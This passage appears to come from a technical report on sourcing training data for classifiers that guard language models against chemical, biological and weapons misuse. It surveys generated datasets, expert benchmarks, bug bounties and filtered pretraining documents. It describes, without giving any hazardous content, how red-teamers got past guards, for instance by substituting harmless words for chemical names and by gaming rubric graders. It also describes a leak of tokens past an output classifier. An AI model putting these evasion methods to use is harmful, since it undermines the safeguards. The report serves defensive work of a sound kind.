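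The test is demanding for new disguises but reveals little about new hazards, because every attack uses one of the same ten questions. Helpful-only models also wrote both the training examples and the answers used for grading. If those models shared a gap in their knowledge, that content would be missing from both the training set and the test, so the score would not fall. A developer with a weaker writer model could get a high score in the same way.

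The output classifier did better on the reserved attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the new jailbreaks often garbled the model's answers and made them look more suspicious. If so, incompetent answers may be easier for a guard to catch than competent ones, which is another reason to include competent answers in its training.

In 2026, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* described replacing the two separate guards with one that reads the request and the answer together. Some attackers had got past the original guards by telling the model to use harmless words in place of chemical names. The new guard more than halved the number of successful attacks but increased compute by 50%. To reduce this, Anthropic first screens every exchange with a probe of the model's internal activations, which takes little compute, and sends only suspicious exchanges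 for a closer check. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. It adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the original guards.

Both changes create problems for a developer with a filtered model. A guard that reads whole exchanges needs training requests paired with their answers, and the filtered model can't supply the answers. The probe depends on the protected model's internal representations, and Rathi and Radford's results suggest that a thoroughly filtered model distinguishes poorly between texts within a removed subject. Anthropic lists automated red teaming and examples aimed at the boundary as possible future improvements, so it had evidently not settled how best to produce near-misses.

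### Sixty thousand dialogues from a few hundred scenarios

Martin and Roger (2026) describe a simpler pipeline in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* They generated a dataset on chemical harm using the harmful half of Sharma and colleagues' constitution, and a dataset on cyber harm using their own constitution.

A helpful-only model first writes 10 one-sentence descriptions of users and 200 scenarios. For each combination of user, scenario and label (block or allow), it then writes 15 dialogues, each with one request and one answer. The maximum is

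$$10 \times 200 \times 2 \times 15 = 60{,}000.$$

This takes only 4,000 prompts at the dialogue stage, since each prompt asks for 15 dialogues. The team describes the 200 scenarios as 100 to block and 100 to allow. If each scenario had only one label, the maximum would have been 30,000 dialogues, so the model must have written dialogues with both labels for every scenario or started with 200 scenarios for each label.

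The model produced 53,333 dialogues. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded each one on six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the user had a legitimate purpose, and the team compared the grades with the intended labels. About one in eight dialogues failed this check, even though the model that wrote them would comply with the requests to do so. Filtering left 46,623 dialogues, or 78% of the maximum. The criteria mostly concern cybercrime, so these counts presumably describe the cyber dataset.

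The dataset is less varied than its size suggests. Fifteen dialogues about one user in one scenario differ mainly in wording, so most of the variety in content comes from the few hundred scenarios. A filtered model would struggle to write even those, because each harmful scenario has to describe a specific hazardous situation.

Martin and Roger also told the writer to avoid grey areas and stick to clear-cut cases, which makes the labels more reliable but leaves few near-misses. A model trained on the cyber dataset also flagged chemical harms and misinformation, even when its prompt asked only about cyber attacks. The harmless list used by Sharma and colleagues includes harmful topics from other fields to prevent this, but the cyber constitution has no such entries. Their absence may explain the mistaken flags, although Martin and Roger did not test this. They largely corrected the problem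 by training the model further on general instructions.

Generalisation from one kind of harm to another could also help a developer who is short of examples. Training a model on cyber harm produced 75% of the improvement in spotting dangerous actions by AI agents that training directly on agent transcripts did. Adding cyber examples to a small set of agent transcripts helped even when the cyber examples outnumbered the transcripts by 14 to 1. A developer whose model lacks knowledge of biological weapons might likewise use it to write many examples about other hazards, then add a few biological ones from elsewhere. However, the other training subjects transferred less well than cyber harm, and the study did not test transfer from cyber harm to weapons.

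### An open guard trained only on requests

HaloGuard, which Astroware AI released in July 2026, classifies only requests, so its training set needs no hazardous answers, which a filtered model is least able to write. Its two versions, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, are built on Qwen3.5 models. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a dataset of about 1.26 million requests, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are near-misses and 17% are ordinary and harmless.

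The constitution behind them is far more detailed than the one for chemical weapons. It divides 46 policies, three of them on CBRN weapons, into 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, it lists the legitimate uses most easily confused with it and the words they share. Arson, for example, shares much of its vocabulary with fire investigation.

To avoid artificial-sounding text, the writer model imitates the length and tone of existing prompts from a pool of about 161,000, which the team took mainly from public safety datasets such as WildGuard and Aegis. In a single response, the model writes a harmful request and a near-miss that keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary but changes the purpose. Other checks reject or rewrite near-misses that drift into usable instructions. These checks address the problem that led Sharma and colleagues to drop their red-team data, but they are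 only as reliable as the model that runs them.

The team does not name the model that wrote the English requests, so outsiders can't tell whether the CBRN requests reflect real knowledge of the subject or just the names of the categories. Two Qwen models, xAI's Grok 4.20 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b translated the English requests into about 45 other languages.

OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training data for CBRN content, so a hazard-filtered model did help produce this guard's training set. That model translated requests into Arabic, Persian and Urdu, while a Qwen model translated requests into Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On a multilingual test, the smaller guard wrongly flagged 22.9% of harmless requests in Arabic script and 22.5% of those in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It missed 2.0% and 1.4% of harmful requests, respectively. The similar results suggest that gpt-oss translated well,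 but the test covers every kind of harm and the results include no separate figure for weapons.

On seven public English-language tests, the smaller guard had an average F1 score of 90.9, compared with 87.0 for the best rival. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. The guard missed 9.5% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. These are good results for such a small model, but they don't show that the near-misses caused them, because *HaloGuard 1.0* doesn't compare the guard with one trained without them. The writer model had also imitated prompts from the training portions of WildGuard and ToxicChat, which may help explain HaloGuard's large lead on the tests from both.

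### How faults in generated data show up

**Repetitive style** is common in model-written requests, which tend to be grammatical, explicit and similar to one another, while real users make mistakes and leave things out. A guard can then score well on generated tests and do worse on real traffic. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that models also tend to write longer requests than they were asked for. The damage is greater when a stylistic feature appears mostly under one label. In an early version, the team translated only the harmful requests, and the guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, rating a Chinese sentence about the nice weather as almost certainly unsafe. The team now translates both sides of each pair.

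Confident but wrong content is harder to notice because it looks like good data. *HaloGuard 1.0* used web searches to check the real laws, court cases and events that guide its near-misses, and corrected errors in about 3% of the citations. Those facts are public, but searching for the details of a weapon is harder and may itself spread dangerous information. Sharma and colleagues compared some answers with those of a helpful-only model, but both models can make the same mistake. These errors may go unnoticed until an expert reads the examples or the guard fails to stop a competent answer.

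A simple search for familiar phrases can miss refusals. One of HaloGuard's translation models refused a request in Swahili, and a filter that looked for English wording let the refusal into the training set under a harmless label. The team now uses a second model to compare the meaning of each translation with 16 typical refusals, which clearly separates refusals from real translations. But removing the refusals shrank the harmful side of the training set more than the harmless side, because the translation models typically refused between 5% and 20% of harmful requests in each language. The team thinks this contributed to the guard's poor results in Indic and Southeast Asian languages, where the smaller version wrongly flagged about two-thirds of harmless requests.

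**Labels inherited without a check** are a risk whenever a pipeline labels text by the instruction given to the writer. Grading the text, as Martin and Roger do, is one remedy, but it works only if the grader understands the material. *HaloGuard 1.0* shows what happens when it doesn't. Each translation inherits the label of its English original, and a model checks that translations of harmful requests still ask for the same thing. In a trial with Amharic, the checker rejected 29 of 30 harmful translations that a manual review found to be accurate. The team switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so translations into those languages keep their labels unchecked. A hazard-filtered model would probably be just as unreliable at grading detailed text about weapons.

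## Examples from experts and red teams

Errors in generated data often go unnoticed until an expert reads it, so a developer might ask experts to write the examples instead. The developer can also pay red teams to attack the guarded system and keep records of what they tried. Experts write accurate material but not much of it, and they rarely write out the hazardous answers. Red teams produce far more text, but most of it is failed attacks.

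### Questions that stop short of the hazard

WMDP, a test of a model's hazardous knowledge, is a good example of what experts will and won't write down. Academics and technical consultants wrote its 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, at a cost of more than $200,000 (Li, Pan and colleagues, *The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). The public version has 3,668 questions (*Exploration Hacking*, 2026).

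The experts began with threat models, which describe, stage by stage, how someone might use a language model to develop an attack. They then wrote questions about what an attacker would need to know at each stage. They left out the most dangerous knowledge because publishing it would help attackers. Each question is a proxy for that knowledge and may cover earlier research that leads to the hazard, a closely related topic just short of it, or one component of it.

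At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. The team immediately dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two further experts screened each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and outside lawyers helped the team check that publication would comply with US export controls.

In the process, the team removed 122 sensitive biology questions, which it kept private and used to test whether the proxy works. Two open-weight models scored about the same on the sensitive questions as on the public ones, both before and after the team used an unlearning method to remove the models' knowledge of the subject. A model's score on the public questions is therefore a reasonable guide to what it knows about the sensitive ones. But Li and colleagues didn't train a guard, so we can't tell whether one trained on the public questions would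 recognise the sensitive ones.

Proxy questions are also awkward to label. If a developer marks them as hazardous, the guard will learn to block the legitimate science around the hazard. Similarly, when Li and colleagues tested their unlearning method, it removed introductory virology and computer security from one of the models along with the hazardous knowledge. Their examples of what to keep came from Wikipedia and weren't chosen for their biology or computing, so they didn't show exactly where the removal should stop. A guard trained without harmless near-misses has much the same problem.

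The alternative is to label the proxy questions harmless and use them as expert-written near-misses. That may be the better use, since a guard doesn't necessarily need to block dual-use knowledge of this kind. The right label depends on what the developer's policy prohibits, and some of the questions are probably too close to the policy's boundary for either label to be safe.

### Matched pairs and rubrics

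*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset closer to what a guard needs. Its public part contains 500 adversarial prompts, each with a benign version and a grading rubric. Of these, 180 concern CBRN weapons or explosives, and the rest concern political violence, terrorism and crime. All the material is unclassified. Scale AI, which made the dataset, gives a total of more than 1,010 adversarial prompts, so it has kept about half of them private. This helps keep the test valid, because a guard trained on the public half could score well on it even if it were a poor guard.

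Experienced red teamers tried attacks on models from several developers and then wrote each attack as a single prompt. A second expert checked that the prompt tested a safeguard against a security risk. The red teamer also wrote a benign version of the prompt, which covers a similar topic for an innocent purpose, such as learning about a historical event.

These pairs could be used directly to train an input classifier, and they help to separate topic from intent. But many may be too easy to count as near-misses. In one pair, the benign version keeps the wording of the request but replaces a banned substance with a common medicine, so a guard could tell the two apart by the substance's name. The 26 models that Knight and colleagues tested refused only 4.3% of the benign prompts on average, which also suggests that most were not difficult. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most cautious model, refused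 21.8%.

Each rubric has four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the answer to one particular prompt contains specific kinds of help that a malicious user couldn't easily get elsewhere. Three language models answer every question, the majority answer counts, and the harm score is the percentage of questions that get a yes. These verdicts matched human judgments about 89% of the time overall and 88% on CBRN weapons and explosives.

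A developer can use such rubrics to label a writer model's answers, which is safer than assuming that the model followed its instructions. However, their questions mostly check whether a kind of detail is present, not whether it is correct, so a hazard-filtered generator that invents the details could score highly.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) adapts this approach to Korea and keeps the adversarial prompt, benign version and rubric. For tasks tied to a particular culture, the team translates both the prompt and the rubric and replaces foreign places and institutions with local ones. This produces more examples from each expert-written item with little extra work, but the underlying hazard stays the same.

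### What experts add and where they run short

Experts can tell a correct hazardous answer from a plausible wrong one. A filtered model can't do this, and an unfiltered model may get it wrong. Experts also know which questions someone would need to ask partway through a difficult process, including those that never mention a weapon. They can also judge borderline cases, where a researcher and an attacker might use nearly the same words.

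But an expert in attacking models may know little about weapons, and vice versa. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators are expert red teamers but lack the deep specialist knowledge of real malicious actors. A developer would probably need both kinds of expert to work together on each item.

Even specialists need to check each other's work. For *HelpBench* (2026), a test of how well models advise people on privacy, safety and security, one researcher drafted the factual criteria for each of 450 rubrics, and a second researcher with expertise in the topic reviewed them. The review often required more research and discussion and led to extensive changes. These reviewers could look things up and talk freely because the subject is harmless, but weapons experts may not be able to do either.

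Labelling finished answers seems to cause less disagreement. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, had two raters classify 11,400 model responses as safe or unsafe and sort them into eight finer classes, with arbitration to settle disagreements. The raters' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.87, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is high, but many of the responses were presumably plain refusals or plain compliance. Agreement would probably be lower on near-misses, which are the responses a developer most needs an expert to label.

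The number of examples needed is a more serious limit. If every example cost as much as a WMDP question, matching the 46,623 dialogues that Martin and Roger generated would cost about $2.2 million, and matching HaloGuard's 1.26 million requests about $61 million. Even these figures are too low for an output classifier, because a full answer takes much longer to write than a multiple-choice question.

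Experts are also reluctant to write those answers. Neither WMDP nor FORTRESS contains any long hazardous explanations, and Li and colleagues avoided the most dangerous facts. The law can also restrict what experts write, and Anthropic developed its classifier for nuclear content with the US government.

Experts are therefore better suited to writing a few hundred requests and difficult near-misses, and to checking samples of model-written examples, than to producing most of a training set. The full answers have to come from another source. Experts can also write a test set that doesn't have the same gaps as the writer model's examples.

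### A bug bounty as a source of data

Anthropic's bug bounty for its first Constitutional Classifiers tested the system, but it also shows what a developer gets by paying outsiders to attack a guard. Sharma and colleagues ran it through HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security testers. They received 800 applications and invited 405 people, chosen for their experience, available time and ethical judgment. About 183 took an active part, defined as sending at least 15 queries and being blocked at least three times.

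The participants were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten of the team's CBRN questions. Anthropic told them how the guards were arranged and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the attack got the model to answer. The participants submitted 113 reports and received $95,000 in total, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys about their working hours. From those surveys and the usage logs, the team estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

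The table compares what the bounty paid with the cost of WMDP.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP question, full set | $200,000 ÷ 4,157 | at least $48 |
| WMDP question, public version | $200,000 ÷ 3,668 | at least $55 |
| Bounty report | $95,000 ÷ 113 | $841 |
| Answer in a bounty report, if every report had ten | $95,000 ÷ 1,130 | $84 |
| Hour of red teaming | $95,000 ÷ 4,720 | $20 (range $13 to $29) |

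A report cost 15 to 17 times as much as a WMDP question but could contain up to ten answers. The hourly figure is low for skilled work because the bounty paid for results, not time. The true figure may be slightly higher, since people who report their own hours tend to overstate them. The bounty figures exclude staff time and computing costs.

The comparison also leaves out most of the bounty's data. Each report took roughly 42 hours of attempts, nearly all of which failed, and a developer can use the failed attempts to train an input classifier. However, the bounty doesn't provide the expert checking that every WMDP question went through.

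### How the bounty graded answers

To judge whether an attack had worked, Sharma and colleagues had helpful-only models answer the ten questions. For each question, they built a rubric listing the important information those answers shared. A language model then scored each submitted answer against the rubric. An attack counted as a success on a question if its answer scored at least half the average for the helpful-only answers.

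By that standard, no report answered all ten questions, and nine reports answered more than six. When the team required as much detail as a helpful-only model gives, no report answered more than five.

The participants who submitted the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading. Some reworded a question until it sounded innocent and was no longer quite the same question. Others got the model to write answers so long that they happened to cover many rubric items. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers scored much higher than their usefulness justified. A developer who used the scores as training labels would therefore mark a lot of long-winded, fairly harmless chemistry as hazardous.

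The team later ran a random 10% of the bounty's queries on other versions of the system, including a helpful-only model with no guards. Even that model gave a successful answer to only about 16% of them, probably because participants had often changed the meaning of their questions to get past the guards. An attack's stated target is therefore a poor guide to its label, and someone has to check what the text asks for.

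Successful reports were also spread unevenly across questions. At the half-detail threshold, the easiest question had more than 30 and the hardest had only four. Red teamers concentrate on whatever works, so training a guard on their successes would provide few examples of the content that was hardest to extract.

Successful attacks become rarer as the guard improves. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a follow-up from January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report further red teaming with eight target questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight in at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Against guards of the older design, participants found 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, or about one in 53,000. Against the newest system, they found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries and about 1,700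 hours of work. A developer with a strong guard will therefore collect very few new examples of successful attacks.

Successful attacks also tend to produce worse answers than a model normally gives. The same team tried two disguises on Claude Opus 4 with graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one disguise and to 49% with the other. An output classifier trained only on red-team transcripts would therefore learn from degraded answers, even if the model that wrote them had all the hazardous knowledge.

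Anthropic seems to train its guards on some red-team exchanges. One of its tests used about 7,000 exchanges, all from red teamers whose exchanges had never been used in training, which implies that other red teamers' had. Separating the data by person is sensible because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other, so having them in both the training and test data would make the test too easy.

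### When the target has nothing to reveal

All of this assumes that the model under attack has the hazardous knowledge. If a red team gets past the refusals of a hazard-filtered generator, the model will comply but write something vague or wrong. The transcript still contains a real attack that can be used to train an input classifier, but it isn't useful for training an output classifier because it has no competent hazardous answer.

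The bounty's grading method also wouldn't work here, because its rubrics came from the answers of helpful-only models, and a helpful-only version of the filtered model couldn't supply those answers. Even with a rubric from elsewhere, nearly every attack would fall short of the threshold, as in automated red teaming. The system would appear almost perfectly secure even with the guard switched off, so the result wouldn't show how well the guard works. Participants would rarely earn a payment, so they would have little reason to continue.

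Experts could write the rubrics, as they did for FORTRESS, but if the rubrics only check for detail, a filtered model might get credit for invented facts. Rubrics that list the correct facts would avoid this, but the experts would then have to write down much of the hazardous content they prefer to leave out.

The usual remedy would be to put the same guard in front of an unfiltered model and have the red team attack that instead. This stand-in can be any of the unfiltered models discussed earlier as possible sources of training examples. With GRAM, for example, the developer could switch the hazard module on for the test and leave it off for the public. The stand-in should refuse in much the same way as the generator, so that attacks on one also work on the other.

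The model that red teamers attack may not need to closely match the model being protected. Cunningham and colleagues compared two guard designs, one protecting Claude Opus 4 and the other Claude Sonnet 3.7. They didn't think the difference in models affected the comparison much, because Sharma and colleagues had found that robustness depends mainly on the guard. In that earlier work, refusal training lowered the success rate of the sampled bounty attacks only from about 16% to 14%, while adding both guards lowered it to 0.5%. Knight and colleagues also found that prompts written against one group of models worked about as well on open-weight models outside that group. However, none of these tests involved both a filtered and an unfiltered model.

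The main drawback of a stand-in is that a successful attack gives an outsider a competent hazardous answer, whereas a successful attack on a filtered generator reveals very little. A bounty invites hundreds of people to try such attacks. Software mistakes also matter more with a stand-in. During Anthropic's bounty, a flaw let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the text as harmful.

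Sharma and colleagues reduced the risk from participants' transcripts by choosing ten questions whose answers would not themselves be dangerous to reveal. But these answers, like the WMDP questions, are proxies, so the guard still isn't trained on the most dangerous material.

The developer could also keep the stand-in out of the attackers' reach. Outsiders would attack the filtered generator, and the developer would later run their prompts on an unfiltered model in-house, much as Sharma and colleagues reran a sample of the bounty's queries. The developer could then tell participants only whether an attack had worked. Participants in the bounty similarly learned which of their answers had passed the threshold, but not their exact scores.

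Only the developer's staff would then see the hazardous answers. But many attacks unfold over several turns, and each message depends on the model's last reply. If the developer takes the user's messages from a conversation with a filtered model and replays them to an unfiltered one, they may not make sense after the new replies. Replaying should therefore work best for attacks that fit in a single prompt. For longer attacks, a small group of vetted red teamers with direct access to the stand-in seems better than an open bounty.

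### Multiplying a few attacks into many

Since successful attacks are scarce, a developer will want to get as much as possible from each one. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested a method for this called jailbreak proliferation. A language model reads an observed attack, summarises how it works, and writes new attacks in the same style that ask for other harmful things. The developer then trains a guard on the new attacks.

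The team used six types of attack, including role-play, coded text and conversations that escalate gradually. For each type, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct tried 1,000 times to write a variant. The team wrote the opening words of each reply so that the model would comply. They then fine-tuned Llama-Guard-2-8B, an input classifier, on the variants and ordinary user queries, and placed the classifier in front of three models.

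After the guard was trained on variants of a single example of each attack type, the success rate of new attacks of those types fell by a factor of more than 240. For modified versions of those attacks, which were not in the training data, it fell by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly, perhaps partly because the guard was also trained on queries from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that the team used to measure refusals.

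Attacks succeeded much less often when the guard trained on more variants. Averaged over familiar and modified attacks, the success rate was 12% when the guard trained only on copies of the observed examples and about 1.3% when it trained on the full 1,000 attempts per type. The team repeated the smaller sets until they were as large as the full one, so the improvement came from variety rather than just from more training.

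The capability of the model writing the variants mattered less. Peng and colleagues compared models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, ranked by their scores on a test of general knowledge. Going from the weakest to the strongest reduced the success rate of attacks by about 40%, but a stronger model didn't always produce a better guard. They suggest that how varied a model's output is and how easily it can be made to comply may also affect the result.

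This is encouraging for a developer whose filtered model can still reword and disguise text, since even a small unspecialised model writes fairly good variants. However, the team didn't test a filtered model, and their harmful requests came from AdvBench, a general public list, not from weapons experts. It may be most practical for experts to write the requests, red teams to find the disguises, and the filtered model to combine the two.

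Peng and colleagues designed the method for a system already in use, where the developer notices a new attack and quickly retrains the guard. They warn that this approach is risky if a single answer could do serious harm before the update. A filtered generator reduces that risk, since an attack that gets past the guard usually produces a poor answer. But the method assumes that the developer can recognise successful attacks from the model's output. With a filtered generator, the developer would have to look for suspicious requests instead, or rerun requests on an unfiltered model.

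The variants are also all requests, so they can strengthen an input classifier but not an output classifier.

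## Examples from published literature and the filter's removed documents

An output classifier has to learn from competent hazardous text, which red teams seldom obtain and experts prefer not to write. A developer who filtered hazardous material out of the generator's training data already has a large collection of text on the subject in the documents the filter removed. Knowledgeable people wrote much of it. But most of it isn't hazardous, hardly any of it looks like a conversation, and picking out the useful part takes the knowledge that the generator lacks.

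### How a filter chooses documents

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from published papers. Li and colleagues, who made the WMDP test, had collected papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature: 24,453 on the biology the test covers and 66,360 on general biology. Researchers can apply for access to the first set, so a company that never ran a filter can also start from papers experts chose.

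Llama 3.3 70B built the filter's list of terms by picking scientific terms that are unlikely to appear in ordinary text from 15,231 of the WMDP papers. In a second pass, it confirmed that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. The team kept only the 6,178 terms that had at least 40% of their occurrences in the WMDP papers. In a labelled test set, flagging every document with two or more of these terms caught 98% of the documents on the target subject, but 42% of the flagged documents were about something else. That share rose to 56% when the team added ordinary web documents to the test.

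The classifier that reviews the flagged documents is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, and its expert labels came from the WMDP papers. Since web text rarely looks like a scientific paper, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote each paper on the target subject as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article, which kept the paper's label. Llama 3.3 70B then labelled about 75,000 web documents that the term list had flagged, and classed only about 11% of them as on the target subject. Together with some harmless papers from other fields, these sources provided 198,184 training documents.

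The classifier gives each part of a document a score between 0 and 1, and the filter removes the whole document if any part scores above a threshold. The table shows the share of all documents the team removed under different rules, with approximate counts.

| Rule for removing a document | Main training phase | Final training phase |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more listed terms | 8.42% (34.5 million) | 9.36% (8.3 million) |
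| Two or more listed terms and a score above 0.0105 | – | 4.96% (4.4 million) |
| Two or more listed terms and a score above 0.5 | 0.94% (3.9 million) | 2.02% (1.8 million) |

With a threshold of 0.0105, the filter removed documents even when the classifier rated them very unlikely to be on the target subject. This is sensible for a filter, because a missed document can teach the model something dangerous, while wrongly removing one usually does little harm. But it makes the removed documents a bad source of positive examples for a guard.

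### Why the documents can't go straight into a training set

O'Brien and colleagues printed random samples of what the two-stage filter removed from the final training phase. The samples include a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about how to protect code from copying. Scientific papers were the largest group, often on biomedicine, public health and virology. One of the sampled papers reviews whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease. The team acknowledges that the filters probably have a high false-positive rate, which it did not measure on the real training data.

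A guard trained on these documents as positive examples would block a lot of legitimate medicine, and perhaps any mention of COVID-19. Even the documents the filter correctly removed are proxies, because the team deliberately worked with biology that is only close to weapons knowledge. A filter aimed at real weapons content would catch text that is more dangerous, but journals and the open web presumably contain much less of it.

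Papers also have the wrong format. They contain abstracts, methods sections and citations, and they aren't written in response to a user's request. If all the hazardous examples were academic prose and all the harmless ones were chat answers, the guard could separate them by style alone. It would then miss a hazardous answer written in a chatbot's usual tone. HaloGuard's developers had a similar problem when they translated only their harmful requests, and the guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm.

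### From a document to a training example

Researchers have tried most of the necessary steps separately, but nobody appears to have published a weapons guard trained this way. The whole conversion would look like this:

1. Select the removed documents that are most likely to be hazardous.
2. Have experts or a knowledgeable model relabel them under the guard's own policy.
3. Extract the passages that carry the hazardous content.
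4. Write the request that each passage would answer, and put the passage into the style of a chat answer.
5. Pair each exchange with near-misses from the same journals, converted in the same way.

The developer needs experts or a knowledgeable model to relabel the documents, confirm that the extracted passages are hazardous on their own, and label the near-misses. The filter's classifier can do most of the selecting. A hazard-filtered generator may be able to help write the exchanges, because it would have the passage in its prompt.

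Selecting examples from the removed documents mostly means raising the filter's threshold. In the final training phase, raising it from 0.0105 to 0.5 cut the removed share from 4.96% to 2.02%. Glarou and Jaggi did much the same for another purpose. They filtered out the most medical fifth of their training text, then used only the most medical quarter of what they removed to train their model not to predict medical writing. But a high score shows that a document is about the subject, not whether it is dangerous, which is what the guard has to detect.

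That makes relabelling the hardest step. Its one advantage over generating examples from nothing is that the labeller only has to read. An ordinary chat model that would refuse to write about weapons may still agree to classify a text about them. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B for this kind of classification, and Chen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The developer may therefore be able to use an unfiltered model without first training it to comply. Checking whether its labels are right is harder, as Anthropic's experience shows.

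### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Chen and colleagues wanted to remove CBRN content from pretraining data and had several candidate classifiers to choose from:

- A small language model that they had fine-tuned on labelled examples, in the manner of Sharma and colleagues' guards.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they prompted with a written constitution.
- A very cheap classifier that looks only at single words and word pairs.
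- A search for the names of sensitive items.
- A "canary" model, which specialises in hazardous text.

The canary method compares two models' predictions of the same document. The team made the canary either by fine-tuning a base model on harmful documents or by putting such documents in a helpful-only model's prompt. If $L_{\text{base}}(d)$ and $L_{\text{canary}}(d)$ are the average prediction losses of the ordinary model and the canary on document $d$, the score is in effect

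$$s(d) = L_{\text{base}}(d) - L_{\text{canary}}(d).$$

A large positive score means the canary predicts the document much better, probably because the document resembles the harmful text the canary was trained on. A developer with a few confirmed hazardous documents could use this method to look for more among the documents the filter removed. However, the canary may predict any text on the same subject better, including harmless papers.

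To compare the classifiers, the team had to make its own labelled documents. A helpful-only Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, and the ordinary Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. The prompted classifier did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, and the fine-tuned one came second with 0.94. The team left the name search out of the comparison because it covers only some kinds of harm.

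Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole pretraining corpus, so the small fine-tuned classifier scanned it. Adding the name search brought no consistent benefit. The team also tried adding the prompted classifier, which had done best in the test, as a second step, presumably to recheck what the first had flagged. This made the filter useless. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge than a model trained on unfiltered data, though the difference may be due to chance.

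Chen and colleagues suggest that the cause may be distribution shift, meaning that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test. This is plausible, because every test document was a Claude answer to an exam question, while the corpus contained whatever people had put online. The test was probably also too easy, because the harmful and harmless answers dealt with different topics and a classifier could do well by recognising the topic. The team also suggests that harm is hard to define in a prompt and easier to learn from labelled examples.

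The fine-tuned classifier worked better alone. The team trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of documents in each. At the chosen threshold, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. Guessing gives 25%, so the share of above-chance accuracy that survived was

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67.$$

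The filter removed about a third of the measurable knowledge, with no significant drop in performance on the harmless subjects the team tested. This is a modest result from a model that knew little to begin with. The team also read samples of the text the classifier flagged and found that they matched the content the team wanted to remove. This check can reveal false alarms but not how much hazardous text the classifier missed.

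A developer who relabels removed documents for a guard should therefore test the labeller on real documents that experts have read, even if there are only a few hundred, because tests on synthetic documents can rank the candidate labellers in the wrong order. The result also gives some hope that examples can transfer between formats, since the successful filter was the same kind of classifier that Anthropic uses to guard conversations. But a guard trained on documents would have to transfer in the opposite direction, from papers and web pages to chats, which this experiment didn't test.

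### Writing the request and the answer

Before writing a request, the developer has to find the relevant part of the document. The ModernBERT classifier scores long documents in pieces, so its scores show roughly where the hazardous text is, but one piece can run to several pages. Classifiers that label individual tokens, like those of Rathi and Radford, could mark a passage more precisely. They could also find hazardous passages in documents that the filter kept, because unwanted text often appears inside otherwise harmless documents. Someone who knows the subject would still have to check the passages, since a sentence that is dangerous in context may be trivial on its own.

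The request can then come from back-querying, which is asking a model what question a given text would answer. In *STAR*, Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025) used this method to train a detector of health advice in language models' answers. They had the same format problem, because the public datasets consisted of human-written text and the detector would have to read model-written text. They first showed Llama 3.1 8B a passage and asked which question the user must have asked. They then put that question to the same model in a new conversation and used the answer as a training example in place of the original passage.

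The new answers often drifted from the passages. Cheng and colleagues generated answers from two sets of passages that all contained health advice, but only 54% of the answers from one set and 18% from the other still counted as advice. In one case, a text about an acne treatment led the model to ask what the best diet was, and the answer was a page of general remarks on dieting. Most of the drift came from the question.

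Because of this, the new answers can't simply keep the old labels. Cheng and colleagues used an existing classifier to sort the answers by predicted label, then grouped the answers under each label into 20 clusters of similar texts. A person labelled only the text at the centre of each cluster, and the rest of the cluster received the same label. For a yes-or-no task, that takes 40 decisions, however large the dataset is. When the team checked 40 texts from each of its three sources by hand, 87.5%, 90% and 100% of the labels were right. Most of the mistakes were texts about health that were labelled "advice" but gave none.

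Those mistakes are the health-advice equivalent of near-misses. Harmless and hazardous virology answers share most of their vocabulary, so they would probably land in the same cluster. The harmless answer would then take its label from whichever text was at the centre. Labelling by cluster could save experts time on clear-cut material, but they would still have to read the examples near the boundary one by one.

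The finished detector, with about 400 million parameters, reached 85.1% accuracy on a test of 402 texts, compared with 81.6% for GPT-4o. The difference is significant only at the 90% level. A detector trained only on 1,140 generated examples reached 77.6%, and one trained only on public datasets reached 80.6%, so the generated text was most useful as an addition to real text.

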